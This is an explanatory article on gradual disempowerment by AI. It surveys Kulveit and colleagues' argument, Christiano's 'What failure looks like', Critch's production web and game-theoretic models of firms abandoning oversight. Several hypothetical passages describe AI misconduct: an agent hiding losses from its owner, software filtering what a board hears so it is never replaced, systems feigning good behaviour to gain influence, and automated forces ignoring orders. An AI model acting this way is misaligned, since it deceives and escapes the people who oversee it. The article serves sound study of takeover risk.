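# Gradual disempowerment: how people could lose control to AI systems that plan nothing against them

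## What gradual disempowerment is

Gradual disempowerment is the slow and possibly permanent loss of people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in these areas. Companies, governments and media organisations hand work and decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper, faster or better. Each handover may make sense to whoever makes it, but the worry is that enough of them together will produce a society that runs without people and stops responding to them.

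Some researchers count gradual disempowerment among the existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as threats that would either wipe out Earth's intelligent life or drastically and permanently limit what it could become. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes one very capable system that acquires aims its makers never intended, hides them while people can still correct it, and then uses its skill at planning to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing a career, contrasts this takeover with a gradual scenario in which people could lose control even if developers built AI systems that never deceive anyone and simply follow directions. The guide also reports disagreement about how serious the problem is and great uncertainty about how likely it is.

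The fullest statement of the idea is *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. In it, they argue that steady, incremental progress in AI could permanently disempower humanity, without a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated bid for power by machines. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that July. By October 2026 it had reached general readers through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

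### The six claims

The argument uses the word "alignment" in an unusually broad way. AI researchers mostly apply it to a single AI system, which is aligned if it does what its developer or user wants and would approve of. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole societies as well. An economy or a state is aligned, in their sense, to the degree that it satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They leave aside whether it is just, and they do not suppose that it satisfies everybody. With that meaning in hand, their case consists of six claims:

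1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, that shape everyone's future. These systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on human labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
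4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did and so widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the next. A company can use its wealth to shape regulation, and friendlier regulation can then make it wealthier.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will probably end up disempowered, meaning that they cannot command resources or influence outcomes to any real extent. At the extreme they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

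The opening claim is modest. Kulveit and colleagues grant that markets sustain human trafficking and that states have seized property and carried out genocide. But they argue that even the worst regimes still needed people, who therefore kept some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. 80,000 Hours defends the same claim by pointing to larger populations, greater wealth and longer lives.

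Societal systems can keep trouble from spreading by checking each other, as when a state regulates a market. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can also run the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both public policy and public attitudes.

The list also doesn't include a claim that AI will replace people on the necessary scale. The claims about weakening influence and eventual disempowerment both begin with "if". Kulveit and colleagues argue separately that this replacement will happen, mostly by pointing to competition between firms and between states. A reader could accept all six claims and still doubt that AI will become good enough, or that organisations will hand over enough to it, for the process to end in disempowerment.

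### Explicit and implicit influence

Much of the argument rests on the claim that societies serve people partly because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because of farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom work to earn a living, with no thought for the particular drinker. The drinker has money to spend mainly because she too does work that somebody will pay for. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century, so much of the economy is circular in this way.

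A coffee drinker exerts explicit influence on purpose, for example by boycotting a brand, paying extra for beans from a grower she approves of, or going on strike at her own job. She also has implicit influence without trying, because sellers want her money and employers want her work.

Now suppose that machines do the work all along the chain. A strike would no longer hurt employers, because they wouldn't need the workers. Without wages, fewer people could buy coffee, and a boycott by people with little to spend would barely reduce the seller's income. The government could tax the machines' owners and give the coffee drinker an income. That would move the problem from the economy to the state, because her supply of coffee would then depend on the government's willingness to keep paying her.

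Citizens also have both kinds of influence over a state. They vote, and they pay the taxes, staff the offices, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without coercion. States funded by oil revenue need less of this from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. In culture, people exert explicit influence through schooling, criticism and the moderation of published content. They have implicit influence because beliefs and customs have always needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined the community practising it tended to die out with that community, which loosely limited how harmful a lasting custom could be.

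Implicit influence is hard to measure because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, nobody has ever seen a society without it. Any estimate of its strength has to come from partial cases such as the oil states.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People's loss of influence could stop at very different points. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, while their share of influence shrinks. If a household's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, the household can buy twice as much as before, but its share of total income falls to a fiftieth of what it was, and producers have correspondingly less reason to care what it wants. People might live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income, and GDP figures would look very good. In the end, almost all economic activity might go into computing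 infrastructure and calculations that serve no human purpose.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might stop making goods that only people need, once people are a small enough part of the market. Cheap AI could make entertainment abundant while necessities became unaffordable.

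Kulveit and colleagues use many Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems would make culture largely for one another, and people could neither follow it nor benefit from it.

Under relative disempowerment, a country might still have elections, low crime and efficient services, while its politicians relied on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Under absolute disempowerment, citizens would be unable to understand the rules they lived under, and the state would treat them as a threat or an inconvenience.

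Whether the relative version would be a catastrophe depends on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. 80,000 Hours is less certain, since some versions might resemble a utopia under benevolent AI management, and humanity might one day knowingly decide to hand over the future. It warns of a handover that nobody intended and few would endorse.

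In 2002, Bostrom distinguished two possible outcomes of competition between those who spend everything on growth and those who keep something back for "hobbies", his term for activities that are valuable but unproductive. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would survive but own an ever smaller fraction of total wealth. Otherwise, more efficient competitors would drive them to extinction.

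### Earlier statements of the idea

That passage comes from Bostrom's description of what he called a "whimper", in which a civilisation of humanity's successors evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until almost nothing that people value remains. Bostrom added the idea that an existential catastrophe could be slow and that ordinary competition could cause it.

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described how this could happen to a single firm in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on Slate Star Codex. A battery maker replaces its inventor, its workers, its chief executive and finally its owners with algorithms and robots, each time to increase profit, until it sells batteries only to trucks that haul raw materials for other automated firms. Alexander doubted that such an economy would develop. He argued that companies arise to meet human demand, so a loop of firms serving only each other would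 have to form by accident, and he expected superintelligent AI to arrive first.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gave policymakers a category for this kind of harm. Analysts had divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added "structural" risk, where a technology works as intended and nobody abuses it, but it changes the incentives around it for the worse. Their example was the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one reading of the history, pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

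Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compared the fast and slow routes. Her "decisive" hypothesis covers abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Her "accumulative" hypothesis covers a build-up of smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and mass unemployment, which weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This connected existential risk to the everyday harms that other researchers study as AI ethics. Her slow route still ends in a collapse. In the account Kulveit and colleagues gave a year later, no collapse is necessary, and the economy and the state may keep working smoothly for purposes that are no longer human.

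Other writers described particular mechanisms, among them Paul Christiano in "What failure looks like" and Andrew Critch with his "production web" of automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues' main contribution was to consider the economy, culture and the state together and ask how people's loss of influence in one would affect the others.

### Language models and agents in late 2026

Much of the current concern is about language models. A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. On its own it only produces text. An AI agent is usually a language model that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment system. The user sets a goal, and the model writes out an action. The software carries out the action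 and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing it.

Large companies are adopting agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. The survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions that such answers don't prove use throughout a company. In a survey by the business-services firm Genpact, for example, 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, November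 2026).

Handing tasks to AI was already common at the time of the latest large survey of firms, but few executives had seen it affect jobs. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries and found that 69% of firms used AI of some kind, while nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

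An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, so it could in principle plan against the people it works for. Kulveit and colleagues maintain that their scenario doesn't require such planning, only that individuals and institutions follow their own incentives. Some steps of their argument may still depend on an AI that plans against people.

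## What counts as a strategic planner, and which accounts need one

Whether people could lose control to AI systems that don't plan against them depends on what "planning" means. The word covers at least four abilities, and a system, such as an AI agent that helps run an online shop, can have some without the others.

The most ordinary ability is completing a task that takes several steps. For example, an agent compares suppliers, orders a hundred lamps, checks the invoice and updates the website, and then the task is over.

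Long-run pursuit means working towards one goal for months. For example, the owner asks for the highest profit over the year, and the agent sells lamps at a loss in March because people who buy lamps tend to come back for furniture in the autumn.

Influence-seeking means acquiring money, access or authority because they would help achieve a goal, whatever that goal is. For example, an agent that places orders for a shop might try to get control of the shop's bank account so that it could order faster. Kasirzadeh describes the general argument, known as instrumental convergence, that very different final goals share useful sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources.

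Countering resistance means predicting that people will object and acting so that the objection fails. The agent predicts that the owner will take back the bank account if she sees the March losses, so it leaves the losses out of its report.

A strategic planner combines influence-seeking with countering resistance: it plans many steps to gain or keep power against people's wishes, and it plans for what they will do to stop it. Doing multi-step work or pursuing a goal over a long time shows only planning ability, which is skill at finding and carrying out the steps to a goal. A strategic planner needs that skill, but a system can be very good at planning without ever trying to overcome people's resistance.

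Neither seeking influence nor countering resistance is enough on its own to make an agent a strategic planner. An agent that openly asks its owner for control of a bank account and accepts a refusal hasn't acted against the owner's wishes. A chess program counters resistance on every move, but it gains no power by winning.

### Myopic and narrow systems

People often call an AI system "myopic" or "narrow" to say that it doesn't plan. A myopic system optimises only the immediate result. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as setting prices or ranking posts.

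A system can be far-sighted without being broad, and vice versa. A chess program is narrow but far-sighted, since it will give up a rook now for a checkmate ten moves later. A language model that answers questions about law, cooking and physics is broad, but it would be myopic if its developer had trained it only to make each answer please the reader immediately, regardless of whether the advice worked.

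Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* presents the common view that loss of control requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as versatile as a person, while a bioweapon or a large cyberattack requires only expertise in one dangerous field. That view of loss of control is reasonable for a sudden takeover by a single system. In a gradual loss of control, thousands of narrow systems, one for each job, could in principle together provide that versatility without any of them being general.

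### Four hard cases

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex mentions two pricing programs that accidentally drove a book on fly genetics above $20 million. Very simple rules can do this. Suppose one seller's program always sets its price 1% below its rival's, and the rival's program always sets its price 25% above the first's. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $20 million in the 61st round. Programs like these are narrow and myopic, cannot plan, and do not seek power. A pricing program trained on a whole year's profit might be far-sighted, for example by keeping prices low until a competitor gave up, but it would still be winning the market for an owner who could switch it off.

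A feed-ranking system is harder to classify because its side effects can be large. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano argued about Facebook's news feed in the comments below Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). Ngo thought that the feed steered the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano compared it to a toaster, which steers the world towards more toast. He would have called it steering if the feed had chosen posts for their long-term effect on polarisation. In his view, polarisation happened to follow from short-term results, so a better feed wouldn't reliably produce more of it.

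Christiano thought A/B testing came much closer to strategic planning. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different users and keeps whichever scores better. Running such tests on more users and for longer would push the future towards whatever the company was measuring. The feed itself could stay myopic while the company, through its tests, pursued one goal for months. But Christiano agreed with Ngo that this could steer the very long-term future only if the systems applied what they had learned to situations nobody had tested.

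The automated manager comes from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), which describes software that analyses a company's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions, until managers let it direct the staff and even settle their conflicts. To do this, the software must carry out multi-step work and pursue goals over the long run. It will also meet resistance, and it may offer a bonus in advance to an employee it predicts will object to night shifts. A human manager might do the same, and the board can overrule either the software or the human. The software would become a strategic planner if it began to filter what the board heard so that the board would never replace it.

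Finally, a firm's human executives can do strategic planning on its behalf. They seek market share, expect regulators to object and lobby against new rules. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government when regulators were trying to introduce new rules in 2019. None of these executives needs to want humanity to lose its influence. If they hand the lobbying to an AI agent, the agent's job will be to predict and counter resistance, but it remains their tool as long as they can redirect or stop it. The definition depends on whether the system gains power for itself or for people who still command it.

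### The exchange between Ngo and Christiano

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has caused the most confusion on this point. In Part I, AI becomes much better at hitting measurable targets than at giving people what they want, and human reasoning slowly loses its power to steer society. In Part II, AI systems that seek influence spread through society and eventually take control. Many readers, including Ngo, thought Part I was about narrow systems that weren't agents.

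Ngo's post raised a dilemma for that reading. By the end of Part I, companies are practising extortion and law enforcement is hiding its failures. Ngo asked how anyone could train a narrow system to tell whether a certain type of extortion would lead to an arrest a few months later. A police system that kept its failures hidden while researchers ran surveys and citizens complained would have to reason about as broadly as people do. But a system that general could probably also learn vague goals, as people do from a few words of instruction, so its developers would not need to use reported crime as the target. If the system instead learned the wrong goal and deceived its developers about it, Ngo thought, the story was just the familiar one about AI takeover.

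Christiano replied that he had never meant to draw a distinction based on narrowness or agency. Ngo then asked whether the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, had a detailed understanding of the world and could adapt their behaviour to reach specific goals. Christiano answered "Yes" and explained that people did the trial and error in Part I. They wouldn't understand how the systems worked inside, so they would try many of them and keep those that got good results, which works only for results that people can measure.

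A later comment titled *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"* makes the same correction. It responds to a published summary of Christiano's post and the earlier discussion around it. According to the comment, the systems in the two parts learn different goals. In Part I they learn to produce high scores, and they keep doing so even when this conflicts with what people want. The systems in Part II learn to seek influence, and behave well only until they no longer need to. The commenter counts both as AI takeover.

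Ngo became more sympathetic once they had cleared this up, but he and Christiano still disagreed about how systems would pursue goals over the long run. Developers can easily train a system on tasks that last minutes or days. How it handles tasks that last years depends largely on how it generalizes from its training. Ngo argued that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years, so a system that could do the longer task had probably learned something more general, such as following instructions, which carries no strong bias towards measurable goals. Christiano thought that a system could just as easily learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. He also expected developers to find ways of training for longer tasks, because the short ones are nearly useless. He wrote that the useful ones involve preparing for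 the future and "acquiring flexible influence".

They also disagreed about whether people would notice a system that merely scored well. Ngo pointed out that people can spend far more on judging a system in use than on each example in its training, and he imagined whole academic disciplines studying the most powerful systems. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two. Developers might, for instance, collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. He gave a close to 50% chance that long-term results would be too expensive to train on. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter, and Christiano called the questions about generalisation wide open.

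Ngo had misread Christiano's intention, but part of his objection still holds. Police systems that suppress complaints and hide failures are countering resistance, whatever goal they serve. Christiano also wrote that millions of optimisers would eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix the problem. Selection might produce some of this behaviour without foresight, if police forces kept the methods that brought fewer complaints. Ngo thought such selection would be very weak when each trial takes a year. So the early stages of Part I need no strategic planner, but the late stages come close to needing many.

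### What each account presupposes

Kulveit and colleagues think society could drift away from human interests without any plot by AI systems, even if every system followed its instructions. But the AI they have in mind can rival people in nearly all cognitive work, including investment decisions, economic planning and diplomatic strategy, and that takes a lot of planning ability.

They also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on them. As long as the systems do this for human rulers, they are in the same position as the lobbying agent. In the extreme version, however, the state pursues its own survival and treats citizens as threats to manage. If nobody could redirect such a state any more, the state as a whole would be a strategic planner, even if no single AI system inside it was one.

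The first sentence of Critch's story introduces a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. He tells three slow versions, in which managers, engineers or banks automate at different points, and argues that competitive pressure leads to the same result in each. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it hardly matters who takes which step, although somebody still has to be capable of taking it.

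The slow versions contain no plot against people, although the companies' facilities end up "well-defended" and their boards can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. In Critch's fast version, the organisations run by software are strategic planners by any reasonable definition. They leak information about human companies through anonymous news sites, give homeowners free cars so that they won't support regulation, and send lethal drones to heads of state who might not comply.

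The Slate Star Codex essay contains a similar contrast. Alexander imagines one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade forever without any person or machine needing to understand the whole arrangement. But he also has a "superintelligent" algorithm replace the chief executive, and he describes regulation as a battle of wits. If Brazil banned paving over the Amazon, an automated corporation would look for a loophole, and if it were intelligent enough, it would always find one.

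Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, doesn't require superintelligence. People do most of the plotting in it. Cybercriminals break into household devices, private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and governments spy on their citizens. But some AI assistants put steady pressure on people's opinions and adapt to how they respond. The final collapse starts with a coordinated cyberattack on power grids across three continents, and Kasirzadeh doesn't say who is behind it.

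The table shows which abilities each account requires of its AI systems.

| Account | Multi-step work | Long-run pursuit | Influence-seeking | Countering resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | On behalf of governments; in the extreme version, for the state itself |
| Christiano, Part I | Yes | Yes | As a means to high scores | In the late stages |
| Christiano, Part II | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
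| Critch, slow versions | Yes | Yes | No, beyond expanding production | Hardly |
| Critch, fast version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slate Star Codex, steel and robots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Slate Star Codex, corporations and regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh | Yes | Some | Mostly left to people | Mostly left to people |

Several of these accounts don't require an AI that plans against people, at least until their late stages, but nearly all require AI that is good at planning its work. Christiano accepted this in his exchange with Ngo. He wrote that if everything that steers the future counts as an agent, then he was talking about agents, and he agreed that reasoning of any other kind wasn't a concern. Evidence that AI systems can't complete long tasks would therefore weaken most of these accounts.

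### If influence-seeking emerges anyway

An account may be wrong to leave out strategic planners even if it doesn't need them. Part II of Christiano's post gives a reason to expect them. Training tries out an enormous number of policies (ways of reasoning and choosing actions) and keeps those that perform well. If one of these policies understands the world well and aims at influence, it will perform well too, because developers keep and deploy the systems that do. Developers won't be able to tell it from a system with the intended goal by its results.

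Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence is useful for a great many goals, and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might arrive at roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If its grasp of the goal is still imperfect later on, though, slightly more influence-seeking might improve its performance just as much as a slightly better grasp would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

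Testing might not get rid of influence-seeking behavior. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Whoever checks a system has to understand more than it does, and if people hand the checking to AI, the AI checkers come under the same pressure to seem well-behaved.

At first, influence-seeking systems would do useful work and look harmless. The danger would come once society relied on so much automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. In a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, these systems might have more to gain from controlling what came afterwards than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano also describes a quieter outcome, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it. He argues from how training works and offers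 no experiments.

People living through such a process might struggle to tell which kind it was. Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. He also told Ngo that the slow scenario could end in something abrupt, unless people were too disorganised to resist. Competition may push developers towards systems that plan far ahead in any case. In a comment on Clarke's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that anyone who wants economic, political or military gain has strong incentives to build systems capable of long-term planning on open-ended problems, because such planning brings large returns.

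The distinction would still separate two causes that call for different remedies. If developers found a reliable way to keep AI systems from seeking influence, that would deal with Part II. But firms would still replace workers and governments would still need their citizens less, so Kulveit and colleagues' argument would stand. Critch likewise distinguishes two remedies and thinks both are arguably necessary: giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and easing the competitive pressure to produce.

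The distinction also affects how permanent the loss would be. Clarke lists five things that could keep society stuck with AI systems that pursue the wrong targets: competition that punishes anyone who holds back, lobbying by those who profit, real doubt about whether things are going badly, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves. Only the last needs a strategic planner. Clarke thinks the first three mainly explain how people would come to rely on the systems, and that only dependence or opposition could turn a delay in fixing the problem into a permanent loss. So if no AI system ever plans against people, the claim that people could never win back their influence rests largely on dependence.

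## Why competition pushes organisations to delegate

People would come to depend on AI through many separate decisions to delegate, and competition is the main reason to expect organisations to keep making them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies which insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give AI systems real authority, and may eventually be unable to compete at all.

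They also describe three incentives that would add to the pressure. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security when they hire people, but few comparable rules apply when they use AI. And once a company expects AI to take over a task, it has less reason to train people to do it, so fewer people will know how.

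Competition may push organisations to use AI, and it may also push them to stop checking what the AI does. An organisation can do the first without the second. A bank, for example, could run every loan application through an AI system and still leave each decision to a loan officer. People would lose control only if the bank removed the officer or gave her no time to disagree with the system.

### A game with two firms

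Suppose two firms sell the same service. Each chooses either to keep people in charge of its decisions or to let AI make those decisions with nobody checking. The table gives illustrative profits, with the first firm's profit first in each cell.

| | Second firm keeps oversight | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps oversight | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| First firm delegates | 14, 3 | 8, 8 |

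If the second firm keeps oversight, the first earns 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping oversight. If the second firm delegates, the first earns 8 by delegating and 3 by keeping oversight. Delegating therefore earns the first firm more whatever the second does, and the same is true for the second firm. So both delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept oversight. A firm that delegates alone might win customers with lower prices, but when both delegate, neither gains an advantage and both bear the cost of mistakes that nobody caught.

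Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back wouldn't solve it, because either firm could gain 4 by breaking the promise.

Suppose delegating also has a cost, c, which might include installing the system, compensating people for its errors and losing customers who want to deal with a person. Delegating then gains a firm 4 − c if its rival keeps oversight and 5 − c if its rival delegates. When c is below 4, both amounts are positive and the firm still does better by delegating. When c is above 5, both are negative and it does better by keeping oversight.

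When the cost c is between 4 and 5, each firm does best by copying the other, so there are two stable outcomes. At a cost of 4.5, each firm earns 10 if both keep oversight, and a firm that switched alone would get 9.5. If both delegate, each earns 3.5, and a firm that went back to oversight alone would get 3. A mutual promise to keep oversight would work, because neither firm would gain by breaking it. Without one, a firm has to guess what its rival will do. It expects to earn more by delegating if it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate is greater than c − 4, which is one half in this case.

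Firms may also face different costs. A firm with a cost of 3 will delegate whatever its rival does. The rival, with a cost of 4.5, would have kept oversight if the first firm had, but it delegates because the first firm does.

The numbers don't include harm to workers, customers and everyone else outside the two firms. If both firms earned 12 by delegating, neither would regret it, but people outside could still lose their wages and influence. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't require the firms to end up worse off.

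### Larger markets

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a similar trap from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the job for $30, so the firm saves $70 by replacing the worker. The worker makes up $30 of the lost income through a new job or benefits, leaving them $70 poorer. They would have spent half of that $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker bears only $3.50 of that loss. Its net gain is $66.50, while the ten firms together gain $35.

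In general, let s be the saving and ℓ the lost sales per automated task, N the number of firms, and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but a share of (s − ℓ)/k would maximise the firms' combined profits, provided both shares lie between zero and one. The gap is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. A monopolist has no gap because it bears the whole loss of sales. With the dollar figures above and a very large number of firms, each firm automates twice the share that would maximise their combined profits.

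Each firm's best choice in this model is the same whatever its rivals do, as in the two-firm game with c below 4. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that firms couldn't escape the trap by talking to each other. But their model is about replacing workers, and a firm could lay off half its staff while its directors still made every major decision. The model gives more support to the claim that rivalry increases firms' use of AI than to the claim that rivalry makes them stop checking it.

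In the model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026), anyone who produces less than the average incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall. If the penalty is half the shortfall, someone who produces 80 when the average is 100 ends up with 70, but would keep the full 80 if everyone else also produced 80. In equilibrium everyone produces the average and no one is penalised, but the threat of falling behind still makes people rely on AI more than is good for them as a group.

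The same thing can happen among individual users. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that delegating to AI may benefit each person, but widespread delegation lowers shared standards of evidence. Hila thinks better communication and institutional rules could change this outcome by committing users to each other.

### The production web

Critch's "production web" is a story about how this pressure could affect a whole economy. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the first version, in which management software spreads through nearly every industry because companies that don't use it begin to fall behind.

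The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, as well as new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, so together they need nothing from other companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

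Goods become plentiful and very cheap. Banks run by people are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Anyone who wants to sue the companies struggles to show harm, which under competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are doing well. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

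Critch then changes who automates what, and when.

| Version | What companies automate first | What banks and governments do |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| 1b | Software engineering, with management later | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports |

Version 1c gives governments more of a chance, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When people later ask their governments to shut the network down, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war, and this version, like the other two, ends in human extinction.

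Critch compares a robust agent-agnostic process to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. In the production web, competition makes the process robust, because if one company stops automating, others take its business. Critch adds that it is sometimes easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade one person to stay behind.

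Critch wrote all three endings, so their agreement is not evidence that a real economy would behave this way. One commenter objected that the post assumes much of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, retell the story and divide it into four steps:

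1. People adopt AI while it is helping them.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand over control, both to speed up their own work and to trade with others that work just as fast.
3. People fail to agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. Once automated companies can supply one another, they have no commercial reason to protect people.

The second step adds to the pressure in the two-firm game, because if automated companies prefer to deal with each other, each company that automates makes it harder for the rest to hold out. The companies in the 2021 version roughly maximised production. In the later version, Critch and Russell give them a more ordinary goal, a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status that their software learned by imitating human executives. The later ending is also slightly less bleak, since people might manage to shut the network down, though doing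 so would bring decades of hardship and possibly famine.

### Christiano's objection

Commenting on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate, but he couldn't see why their owners would lose out. He argued that a company whose AI systems served its shareholders could automate just as fully, join the same network, produce just as efficiently and give its shareholders the proceeds. If the company was heading for disaster, an aligned AI chief executive would tell the board. Christiano concluded that the individual AI systems in the story must be misaligned, and thought fixing this was the easiest way to prevent such an outcome.

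He also thought competition would squeeze out human values very slowly. Suppose people on average reinvest 99% of their income and one person reinvests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share will have fallen by only about a third.

Critch replied that boards would give up control one step at a time. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but it complies. Every board would like the others to stop giving up control too, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law can hinder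 one.

Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much work it takes to check the AI's course. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a company could automate fully, keep its oversight and earn nearly as much as a rival without oversight, so the two-firm dilemma would mostly disappear. But if a proper check took almost as much work as building the system, boards would be under strong pressure to skip it.

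Christiano's objection also holds only for people who own shares or benefit from taxes on the profits. An AI chief executive perfectly loyal to its shareholders could still dismiss the entire workforce. The workers would lose their wages and their power to strike, which is the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Efficiency and autonomy

Ngo argued in March 2026 that economic reasoning tends to overlook autonomy, which he defines roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others work against you. Short-term efficiency gains are easy to measure, but the value of autonomy is rarely counted because it matters most when things go badly.

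One of his examples is trade. Moving factories abroad brought economic benefits, but it left the United States relying on Chinese production even for many military supplies. Another is a tax on the value of land, which economists like because it encourages productive use of land. But a community centre would owe as much as a business on the same site, so it might have to earn like a business or close.

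A company that hands its work to AI could make a similar trade. Its accounts would show the wages it saved, but not the loss of staff who could run the business if the AI supplier doubled its prices. Each decision to delegate could look sensible in the accounts while the company became less able to reverse it.

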